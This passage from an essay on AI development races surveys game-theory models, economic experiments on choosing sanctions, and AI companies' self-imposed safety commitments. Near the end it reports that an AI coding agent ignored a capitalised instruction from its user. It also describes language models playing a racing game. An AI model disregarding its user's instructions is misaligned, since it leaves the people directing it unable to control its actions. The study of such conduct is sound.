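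A fine can also fail because the prize is too large. If a lone racer could take 9 of business instead of 4, racing would be worth 6 more than pacing. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine would then have to exceed 24, which is more than the 16 a lone racer would earn. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about rival states, describes the extreme case, in which the parties treat the loss from coming second as infinite. No finite fine would deter a company that thought this way. Someone would need the power to stop the work itself, for instance by blocking a training run, as Amodei proposes.

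### Trading safety for speed

The example leaves out most of what developers decide. They choose how fast to go as well as whether to race, divide their resources between capability and safety, and react to one another over years. Formal models of these choices differ on whether developers would accept a limit and what would make them keep it.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each developer decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The first to finish wins, and disaster is more likely the less care the winner took. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarises the main result as showing that it can be rational for every developer to cut its own safety effort to win, even though this makes a calamity in which nobody wins quite likely. *Racing to the Precipice* also found that the danger can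 rise when developers know more about how far along everyone is. A developer that knows it is just behind can presumably see how little safety it would have to give up to take the lead.

In this model, developers with equal chances of winning would welcome a common safety standard, because it would keep their chances equal and remove the danger. But they would not keep to it on their own. Each developer decides only once, so none can retaliate against a rival that cheats. An outsider would therefore have to check everyone's precautions before the race ended.

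*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both the share that goes to speed and the risk of doom.

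They also found that above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The same thing happens in the invented example if it has four developers instead of two. If all four race, each suffers four harms of 3 and gets 10 − 12 = −2. A developer that paced while the others raced would lose 4 in business and still suffer three harms, leaving it with 10 − 4 − 9 = −3. Each developer therefore races, though it would rather that nobody did. Dziuda makes the same argument in an account from the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), saying that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it had stayed in the market.

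Firms in that position have a strong motive to ask for a law. Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. In his model, a firm can also slow its competitors by acting alone. If it credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This differs from the two-developer example, where B races whatever A does, because firms in the model choose how much to spend on speed and can ease off a little when a rival does. But the commitment is credible only if something stops the firm from speeding up again once its rivals have slowed down. A binding rule is one way to do that, while a public promise probably isn't enough.

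The number of firms also changes the effects of other policies. When there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. When there are many, the extra resources raise the risk. A government that capped computing power without knowing which case applied could therefore increase the risk.

### When a rule can do harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when regulating an AI race is a mistake. In their model, two developers race towards a large final prize and earn smaller sums along the way. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. A careless one skips them and moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. The researchers simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather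 than assuming that each calculates its best strategy.

When the race is short, the final prize dwarfs everything else, and two comparisons give the main result:

1. Two careful developers share the prize, so each gets 1/2. Two careless ones finish s times as fast, which is worth s/2 each per unit of time, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off being careful if p is greater than 1 − 1/s.
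2. A careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize, worth s(1 − p), and the careful one gets nothing. Suppose a developer thinks its rival equally likely to be careful or careless. Adding up the two cases, care earns 1/2 + 0 and carelessness earns (s + s/2)(1 − p). Care wins if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), and this is also the point above which carefulness tends to spread through the population.

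If carelessness makes a developer one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take care voluntarily, so a rule changes nothing. Below 33%, they are careless and better off for it, so a rule would only hold them back. Between the two, they would all gain from being careful, yet carelessness spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and they think a short race needs a rule only there. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the zone of voluntary care disappears, since a larger group is more likely to include somebody careless.

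Developers in the dilemma zone would vote for the rule, but the payoffs imply that the amount of enforcement they would need depends on the risk. Up to a risk of 67%, a careless developer gains enough of an advantage over a careful rival that carelessness is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. From 67% to 78%, each developer would rather be careful if its rival were, as in an assurance game, so a trusted assurance that the rival will be careful might be enough.

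In the model, a regulator has some chance each round of catching a careless developer and taking away its earnings for that round. This makes almost no difference in a short race, because even a developer that lost its interim earnings in every later round would still be racing for the final prize. A fine on this year's revenue could fail for the same reason if a company expected to dominate the market in two years. Anthropic's June proposal is better because its fines rise with each violation, but they still depend on what a company earns now. A regulator would deter carelessness much more strongly if it could stop a company from finishing the race.

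The opposite happens in long races, where the prize is far off. Interim earnings matter more, detection works, and careful developers do well. Han and colleagues find that in some of these races developers are more careful than is good for them, and they recommend less monitoring there. Whether inspection is useful or harmful therefore depends partly on how far away the prize is. Amodei thinks AI has begun to speed up its own development, which suggests a short race, but nobody knows how long the race will be.

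The recommendation to leave risk-takers alone depends heavily on whose gains and losses the model includes. A setback hurts the developer that caused it, or in one variant the other racers as well, and "social welfare" is the developers' average payoff. They can accept a chance of disaster just below the 33% threshold because the prize makes up for it. People outside the industry would bear much of the harm from a real catastrophe without sharing equally in the prize. Counting their losses would shrink the range of risk in which carelessness is acceptable, perhaps to almost nothing.

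A regulator who doesn't know the risk can't tell which zone a race is in. To get around this, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed letting two developers agree to be careful before they race. The agreement holds only if both accept. A developer that accepts and then cheats receives a sanction that slows it down, while one that refuses may race freely without penalty. Many of the simulated developers are careful only with partners who have signed. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back if, and only if, others verifiably do the same.

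A developer gains less by refusing a rule if its rival paces only with those who sign. In the two-developer example, refusing then brings 4 instead of the 11 it would bring if the rival paced regardless. Signing brings 10, so both sign. The researchers found that such pledges produced more careful behaviour in the dilemma zone than punishment alone, and left developers free to take risks where doing so was beneficial. Developers would choose the restriction themselves, but someone would still have to enforce it. The enforcer can be the betrayed partner, which slows itself down by punishing, or an institution outside the race. Such a pledge also doesn't help the public if all the developers would rather race.

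### Pacing without a regulator

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh took up Amodei's proposal within two weeks of his September essay. Their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), examines when two profit-seeking firms would slow down with no government involved. They assume each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at its own steady speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the most capable AI model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

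A firm's profits rise at a rate α as its own capability grows and fall at a smaller rate β as its rival's grows. The result depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs, which the paper illustrates with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

- If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5. If the risk is below 0.5, racing is worth it even for the two firms together. No agreement to pace would last, because either firm could do better by racing for ever.
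- If a rival will race regardless, a firm that slows down gives up (1 − g)α = 1 in the growth of its own profits. If the risk is above 1, slowing down for a while pays even against that rival, so permanent racing isn't stable.
- If the risk is between 0.5 and 1, both pacing and racing are stable. The firms prefer pacing but can remain stuck in a race.

In the paper's worked example, the risk is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader's payoff, relative to its initial profits, is 0.3396 if it slows down first and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is small, but enough to make a sensible leader race.

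Developers in the middle range would choose to pace, and the threat of a renewed race could hold them to it. Both firms pace as long as both always have, and if either one races, both race forever. The threat works in the model because the firms see each other's capabilities perfectly. Real companies would have to interpret rumours, leaks and benchmark scores, and if one misread them, this strategy would start the dangerous race it was meant to prevent.

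Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when firms can hide their progress. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may notice cheating only after a delay. During a delay of length L, a firm that races gets ahead by (1 − g)L, and it keeps much of that lead even if the rival responds. At intermediate risk, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it. Mowshowitz doubted that the disclosure parts of Amodei's plan would achieve much unless somebody acted on the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival acts on them, so inspectors might be enough without fines.

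Armstrong and his co-authors found that information can make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps. The results probably differ because developers in the Armstrong model choose only once, so they can use what they learn to calculate how much risk to take but not to reward restraint. Firms in the Fudenberg and Koh model can respond to each other indefinitely.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, is less encouraging. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rival stops. But if the firms can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out hoping the other will stop first. A law could help such firms a great deal just by making them stop at the same time.

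When the risk is below the lower cutoff, the firms would reject a limit, and only a government could impose one. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. They note that firms that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to pace themselves. A risk can therefore be low enough for the firms to prefer racing and still be far too high for everyone else.

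### A common limit for three labs

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan used illustrative numbers to estimate the difference between racing and following a common rule. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They start with a system that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime.

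Gan asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A rule that set one pace for all the labs, in their joint interest, would add a month of delay whenever it lowered H by 0.0025, the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. A racing lab demands a reduction of

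Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the cost of waiting, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the value at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much. The cost of waiting counts three times because each lab considers only a third of the industry's danger. That makes 0.0075, and nearly all the rest comes from competing for the prize.

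| | Share of computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The labs in this model would choose the rule. By Gan's figures, after accounting for the chance of survival and the loss from waiting, each lab's stake is worth roughly three times as much under the unlimited rule as in the race, and about twice as much under the rule with a 12-month cap. But the unlimited rule leaves almost no computing power for capability research, which in practice is close to the pause that Amodei rejects. The capped rule is therefore a better guide to what pacing might achieve.

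Restraint by one lab alone brings only 27% of the improvement that the common rule brings. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Gan adds that a voluntary promise to keep the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up. His formulas imply that if one lab secretly went back to 50% while the others kept to 0.06%, it would win the prize about 96% of the time. Even with a chance of catastrophe of about 40%, its expected payoff would be roughly 40% higher than if it complied. The rule therefore needs enforcement, including a way to detect hidden research, which the paper does not model.

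Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race. In the model, if audits pushed every lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common speed limit, it would be 4%. The testing and auditing in Amodei's plan would likewise do less without the speed limit.

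In the model, labs would also slow to the common pace without a speed limit if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan calls this an ideal case. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

All these figures rest on a scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing labs spend 50% on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the motive to compete for the prize would have to be if labs raced that hard, but it can't be evidence that this motive drives real labs. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%, but a racing lab's demand is only about 7 times that of the common rule.

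### What the models agree on, and what nobody has measured

In each of these models, over some range of risk, developers go faster or take less care than they would if they all chose together. Like A and B, they do this because each gets the full benefit of being ahead and ignores part of the harm. A common limit can then leave all of them better off by their own standards. The models also give little support to the idea that one careful company can fix the problem. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to follow a credible example, but Gan finds that they follow it only partway. In every model that varies the number of developers, the danger is greater when there are more of them.

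Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Gan about how much a government has to do. In their model, good information and the threat of a renewed race can be enough to restrain developers. Gan thinks labs would abandon a voluntary limit, but the labs in his model choose one speed and keep it, so they can't punish a rival that cheats. Real developers can react to each other, though more slowly and with worse information than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A law that combined inspection with a penalty would cover both possibilities, as long as it applied to every developer that could win the race.

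Most of the conclusions depend on the size of the risk, which nobody has measured. In Han and colleagues' short race, it determines whether a rule helps, does nothing or does harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it determines whether the firms would want to pace. Gan's calibration fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no value of κ then makes labs race as hard as he assumes. He cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those answers are not directly comparable with his figure, which assumes a full-speed race and so should be higher than a general estimate. But they show that the model is close to the point where its calibration fails.

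The value of arriving first is almost as uncertain. If customers switch easily to whichever model is best, a lead is worth little and a modest fine might deter developers from breaking the rule, but if the first company to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently, perhaps no fine would be large enough. Researchers could learn something from how long companies have kept customers after losing a technical lead, though a race to automate research may not resemble earlier races.

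The models also assume that developers agree about the danger and correctly work out, or copy, the strategy that benefits them most. Experiments with human players can test only part of that. The models don't allow for a company that changes its mind when the time comes to hold back. A legislature can't settle most of these questions before it votes, but it can find out how good its inspectors are. It could have a company secretly run training jobs that break the rules, with the regulator's permission, and record how often the inspectors notice and how long they take. It could then use the detection rate to work out how large a fine the law needs, and the delay to estimate how far ahead a cheating developer could get.

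## Do people choose to be bound when they are given the option?

Real people may be more cautious or more reckless than the developers in the formal models, and they may reject a rule that would help them. Researchers have tested some of these possibilities by having people play simple games for money.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of online volunteers to play rival companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. A safe move advanced a player one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. The unsafe move also paid more in that round. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other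 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback rose with the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe. For a winner who had made only unsafe moves, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

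Even in the 90% version, players have a strong temptation to make an unsafe move. In a race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 units each, half the prize plus 9 for the rounds. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it. That player averages about 99 units, and the rival gets less than 9. But if both make only unsafe moves, they tie with a 90% chance of a setback each, and average about 7. They would gain a great deal from a rule that held them both to safe moves. In the 10% version, such a rule would leave them slightly worse off, because two unsafe players average 61 units and two safe ones get 59.

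The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. After the opening round, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in each of the others. Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference, and people who had picked riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose the unsafe move.

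Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other explanations and found that the best predictor of an unsafe move was the rival's previous move. In their simpler regressions, the odds of playing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. For a player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after a safe move, that means a chance of about 70% after an unsafe one. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than one player reacting to the other. In a model that gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

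The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but only after a round in which both had been safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's opening move (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern, if anything, reversed. It is probably fairer to say that players tended to match an unsafe rival than that falling behind drove them to take risks.

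If players mainly match each other, some of them resemble the hockey players who would have worn helmets if everyone else had, and they might have held back if they had a trustworthy assurance that their rival would too. The experiment can't show whether they would have, because it had no outside rule, and players could not talk, make an agreement or ask anyone to restrain them both. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdown among the things to test next.

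### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the human players with seven language models that played the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

Each model also played much more uniformly than the people did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns, which covered about 87% of the sequences. All eleven occurred among the humans, but Claude Opus 5 used only two. It played unsafe almost every time in the 10% version and almost never in the 90% version, whereas people's play hardly differed between the two.

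Some of the models might look like more careful developers than people, but their caution depended heavily on their instructions. When Pham and colleagues told models to act as more or less risk-loving executives, the share of unsafe moves changed by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension thoroughly in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. The study is a poor substitute for asking people, and because it did not include regulation, it provides no evidence on whether a model would choose to be bound.

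### Choosing a group that punishes

In other experiments, people could choose a rule. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes one that Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published in *Science* in 2006. They divided 84 players into seven sets of 12, and each set played 30 rounds. At the start of every round, each player joined one of two groups. In both groups, players received 20 units and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the group's members. In one group, players could not respond to what the others had done. In the other, they saw everyone's contributions and could spend more units to punish or reward each other. Each unit spent took three from a punished player or gave one to a rewarded player.

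If all 12 players join the same group and put in everything, each gets 32 units from the pot. A player who puts in nothing while the other 11 put in everything keeps 20 units and receives about 29, for a total of about 49. Free-riding therefore brings about 17 extra units. The others can cancel that gain by spending six units between them on punishment, but each would rather someone else spent them.

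At first only 37% of players joined the group with sanctions. They punished each other so much that they earned an average of 38 units in the first round, compared with 44 in the other group. But free riders started to contribute, and from the fifth round high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free riders in the group without sanctions. By the last round 93% of players chose the group with sanctions. Over the whole experiment, players in the sanctioning group contributed 91% of their units, compared with 14% in the other group.

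This gap exists partly because players who chose sanctions in the first round were already more generous than the rest. But when players switched to the sanctioning group, 80% of them raised their contribution, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 players in seven European laboratories. Between 53% and 69% of players chose sanctions in the first round, so the original players' initial reluctance did not reappear. By the last round, 64% to 97% did. Results from five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria set in advance for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, players with sanctions contributed more in the last round but did not earn significantly more. The move towards sanctions looks fairly robust,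 at least in Europe, though its size varies a good deal.

In every laboratory, the sanctioning groups earned less than the others during the first few rounds, so a player who judged the rule by its early results had good reason to leave. Gürerk found in a later experiment that people were more willing to join a group with punishment if they first saw how earlier players had done in one. If companies are like these players, some opponents of an AI law might change their minds after seeing it work elsewhere.

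Two features of the game make it an imperfect guide to AI regulation. Members of the sanctioning group shared their pot only with each other, so nobody could stay outside and still benefit from their cooperation. A developer outside an AI safety law would still benefit if the law made its rivals less likely to cause a disaster, and it could also take their customers. Players also accepted the risk of punishment for only one round at a time and could leave before the next, which is a much weaker commitment than the ropes around Ulysses.

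The punishment in these games came from other players, whereas the AI companies want a government to enforce their rules. A government might do this better, because players in such games sometimes punish people who have cooperated, and Fehr, an economist at the University of Zurich, reports that this almost disappears when judges decide the sanctions.

### Voting for a rule

A rule may seem to work better among people who chose it simply because cooperative people tend to choose such rules. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment designed to separate this from any effect of the choice itself. Players in a prisoner's dilemma voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner. A computer then randomly selected whether the votes would count. If they didn't, it also randomly selected whether the fine would apply.

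Some players therefore had a rule that their group had voted for, and others had an identical rule that the computer had imposed. The researchers knew how everyone had voted, so they could compare players who had voted the same way. They found that the rule increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it.

*The Democracy Effect*, a later paper, checks this result with a different correction. To see why a correction matters, suppose that 80% of the people who vote for a rule cooperate under it, and 40% of those who vote against it. If supporters make up half of all players but three-quarters of those in groups that pass the rule, 70% of the players in those groups will cooperate. In groups where a computer imposes the rule at random, half the players are supporters and 60% will cooperate. The vote would seem to have raised cooperation by 10 percentage points, though it changed nobody's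 behaviour. The correction weights supporters and opponents by their shares of all players, which lowers the 70% to 60% and removes the false effect.

The effect of voting in the 2010 experiment held up under this method. But the paper found no such effect in a task where each person's pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. This may be because a successful vote shows players that the others intend to cooperate, which matters only if they affect each other's results. AI developers do affect each other, so they might comply better with a limit they agreed among themselves than with the same limit imposed by Congress. However, an agreement would have to include developers who see no need for it, and Meta might well vote against it.

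People don't always vote for a rule that would help them. Dal Bó's review of these experiments adds a new one, which suggests that players' support for efficient rules may depend on how well they understand the game. This would be a serious problem in AI, where developers disagree about the danger.

Researchers could use the same method in Fernández Domingos and Han's race by letting players vote on a fine for unsafe moves and having a computer sometimes overrule the vote. This would show how many players want the fine while they are racing, and whether those who are ahead want it less.

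### Locking up one's own savings

All these games involve rivals. The best-known experiment on people who bind themselves against their own later choices took place at a bank in the Philippines. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 of the bank's current and former clients, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had set as a goal.

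Of the 710 people offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all 710 than in the control group. Because this average includes the people who declined, the difference can't merely be the result of good savers choosing the account.

The survey had also asked people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Some chose the smaller sum when it was available soon but the larger one when the same choice was set months ahead, which is a sign of time inconsistency. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the account, as one would expect if they foresaw their own temptation and wanted protection from it.

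Some of them may also have wanted protection from other people. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account. A woman who can't withdraw her savings can't give them to her husband. Even a personal savings account may therefore be partly a way to bind others, and the motives of binding oneself and binding others are also hard to tell apart when a developer asks for an AI law.

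The experiment shows that a substantial minority of people will give up access to their own money if offered a simple way to do so, but most will not, even when the restriction is mild and they set the goal themselves. The 72% who declined may have expected to save without help, or feared that they would need the money in an emergency. A company could decline to bind itself for similar reasons and still mean what it says about safety.

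### From players to companies

The most useful finding for AI policy is probably that the same people behaved differently under a different rule. A company that is now racing could therefore keep to a limit if it applied to everyone and somebody enforced it, even if the characters of the company's leaders stayed the same. It is much harder to predict from these experiments how many companies would choose such a limit.

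The race's prize was only £2, which might tempt people less than a market worth billions, but a setback that costs a few pounds is also less frightening than a catastrophe. Higher stakes could make people either more or less cautious. A setback also hurt only the player who had it, so the experiment can't show how much people would slow down to protect others.

The players in Gürerk's experiment had 30 rounds to learn, and their early mistakes did little harm. Frontier developers release new models often enough to learn something from each other's conduct, but they may not get a second chance after a severe accident. They would have to accept a rule before seeing what happens without one.

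The players were also ordinary volunteers from online panels and university laboratories, many of them students, and they may think about risk differently from executives who have spent years competing with each other. A player who joined the sanctioning group gave up only their own units, whereas a chief executive who accepts a limit gives up shareholders' profits, and the shareholders may object or replace the chief executive.

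Large AI companies also have more power over the rules that bind them than the participants in these studies had. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman's players could vote on the fine, but they could not change its size, appoint the person who collected it or campaign for exemptions. The Philippine savers chose their own goals, but once the money was in the account they could not easily persuade the bank to rewrite the terms. A large AI company can lobby on every clause of a law before it passes and keep lobbying after it takes effect. It could sincerely choose to be bound and later use its influence to loosen the rule.

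## Why can companies not simply keep their own promises?

A developer can restrain itself without waiting for Congress by publishing a policy, promising to pause if its rivals do, or signing an agreement with them. Any of these is quicker than passing a law, but it will hold only if the company still wants to keep its word when doing so starts to hurt its business.

### A pause that looks good only in advance

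In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz found that people can count on still wanting to follow their plans later only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each further year of delay reduces the value of a thing by the same proportion. Many people instead give extra weight to the present, and they abandon their plans when the time comes to carry them out.

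In an invented example, a developer with no rivals plans a pause for next year. The pause will cost it 6 in lost business when it happens and bring 10 the year after, because its models will be safer. The developer knows these figures from the start, but it counts anything in the future at half its value.

- In advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future. The pause is worth half of 10 − 6, which is 2, so the company plans it.
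- On the day, the cost counts in full and the benefit still counts half. The pause is now worth −6 + 5 = −1, so the company cancels it.

If the company had halved values again for each additional year of delay, the pause would have been worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 in advance and −1 on the day. The company would never have planned the pause, so it would have had no promise to break.

The company will keep its plan if breaking it brings a penalty greater than 1 on the day. A penalty that arrives a year later counts half, so it must exceed 2, and if the company has only a one-in-four chance of facing it, the penalty must exceed 8. If a pause has a benefit of 10, the company will plan it whenever the loss from pausing is less than 10, but without a penalty will carry it out only if the loss is less than 5. A company that has kept several promises involving small losses has therefore not shown that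 it would keep one involving a large loss.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the problem can arise without this bias towards the present. A government may announce that it will not build flood defences on a plain, to discourage people from building houses there. But if people build anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible policy, because the announcement can no longer influence where they build. People who foresee this will ignore the announcement.

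A company's promises can also lose their purpose in this way. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. A promise to pause might attract engineers too, but they would already have helped to build the model by the time the pause fell due. They could still resign if the company broke its word, and future candidates would hear about it. Losing staff and recruits may be the largest penalty a developer faces for breaking a private promise.

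### Temptation, evidence and rivals

A company might also cancel a pause for better reasons. If it learns beforehand that the pause will bring a benefit of only 5 instead of 10, it should cancel even if it gives the future full weight. It would also cancel if a rival sped up so that it would lose 11 by pausing instead of 6, because it would then have the hockey player's problem.

A company that gives in to the temptation to break a promise can usually cite new evidence or a rival as the reason, and its executives may believe the explanation themselves. It would help if the company said in advance what evidence would release it from the promise and let someone else decide whether that evidence existed.

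Investors are one likely source of temptation. Shareholders may accept a pause planned for next year more easily than one that reduces this quarter's revenue. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, the company had warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the shares fell below their initial price of $83 the week after the listing. A private company's owners can press for growth too, but they don't see a new share price every day. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety efforts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*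 (2026).

Contracts for computing power can also make a promise to pause harder to keep. A developer with a long-term chip contract must pay whether or not it is training anything. It should have allowed for this when it planned the pause, but idle machines are probably harder to accept once the bills arrive. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* argues that returns have not yet justified the cash each round of training requires, and counts this among the forces behind the race.

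A promise that rests on one executive's convictions may also lapse when that executive steps down, because new leaders may feel less attached to promises they didn't make. The Tribune reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to work on broader questions about AGI and its governance. A change of leader is not strictly time inconsistency, since a different person is deciding.

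### Rules that a company writes for itself

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would not release a model it judged too risky until it had adequate safeguards. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had not fully kept this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had set capability thresholds for level 4, though it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised.

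This was a fairly small lapse, and the revised approach may have been better. But the company that made the promise also decided when it no longer applied. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, which looks more like the hockey player's problem than Ulysses's.

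Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, California's transparency law. Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, thinks this shows that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". If he is right, developers may promise less when a regulator can enforce their promises, though the promises they still make would be harder to abandon.

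Anthropic's newest rule for itself requires it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, it may still use the model for work on alignment, security and safety. The Straits Times reports Amodei's view that even a short delay stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

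The wait probably delays Anthropic only slightly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the company lost all of that help for 14 days, it would make about as much progress as it normally makes in seven, so it would fall about a week behind. The actual delay would be shorter because its researchers can go on using older models. By the same reasoning, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would set the company back by at most 30 to 45 days. The 14-day rule may well be one of those easy promises that a company would keep anyway.

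Anthropic could also end the rule whenever it liked, and it decides what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, because research into why a model makes mistakes may also show how to make it more useful. Tech Trenches compares the rule to the written instructions its author gives his AI coding agents. One agent ignored an instruction in capital letters. He trusts only restrictions that he has built into the software. Anthropic could similarly bind itself much more firmly by locking its capabilities researchers out of the new model for 14 days and giving an outside evaluator control of the lock.

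### Promising to pause if others do

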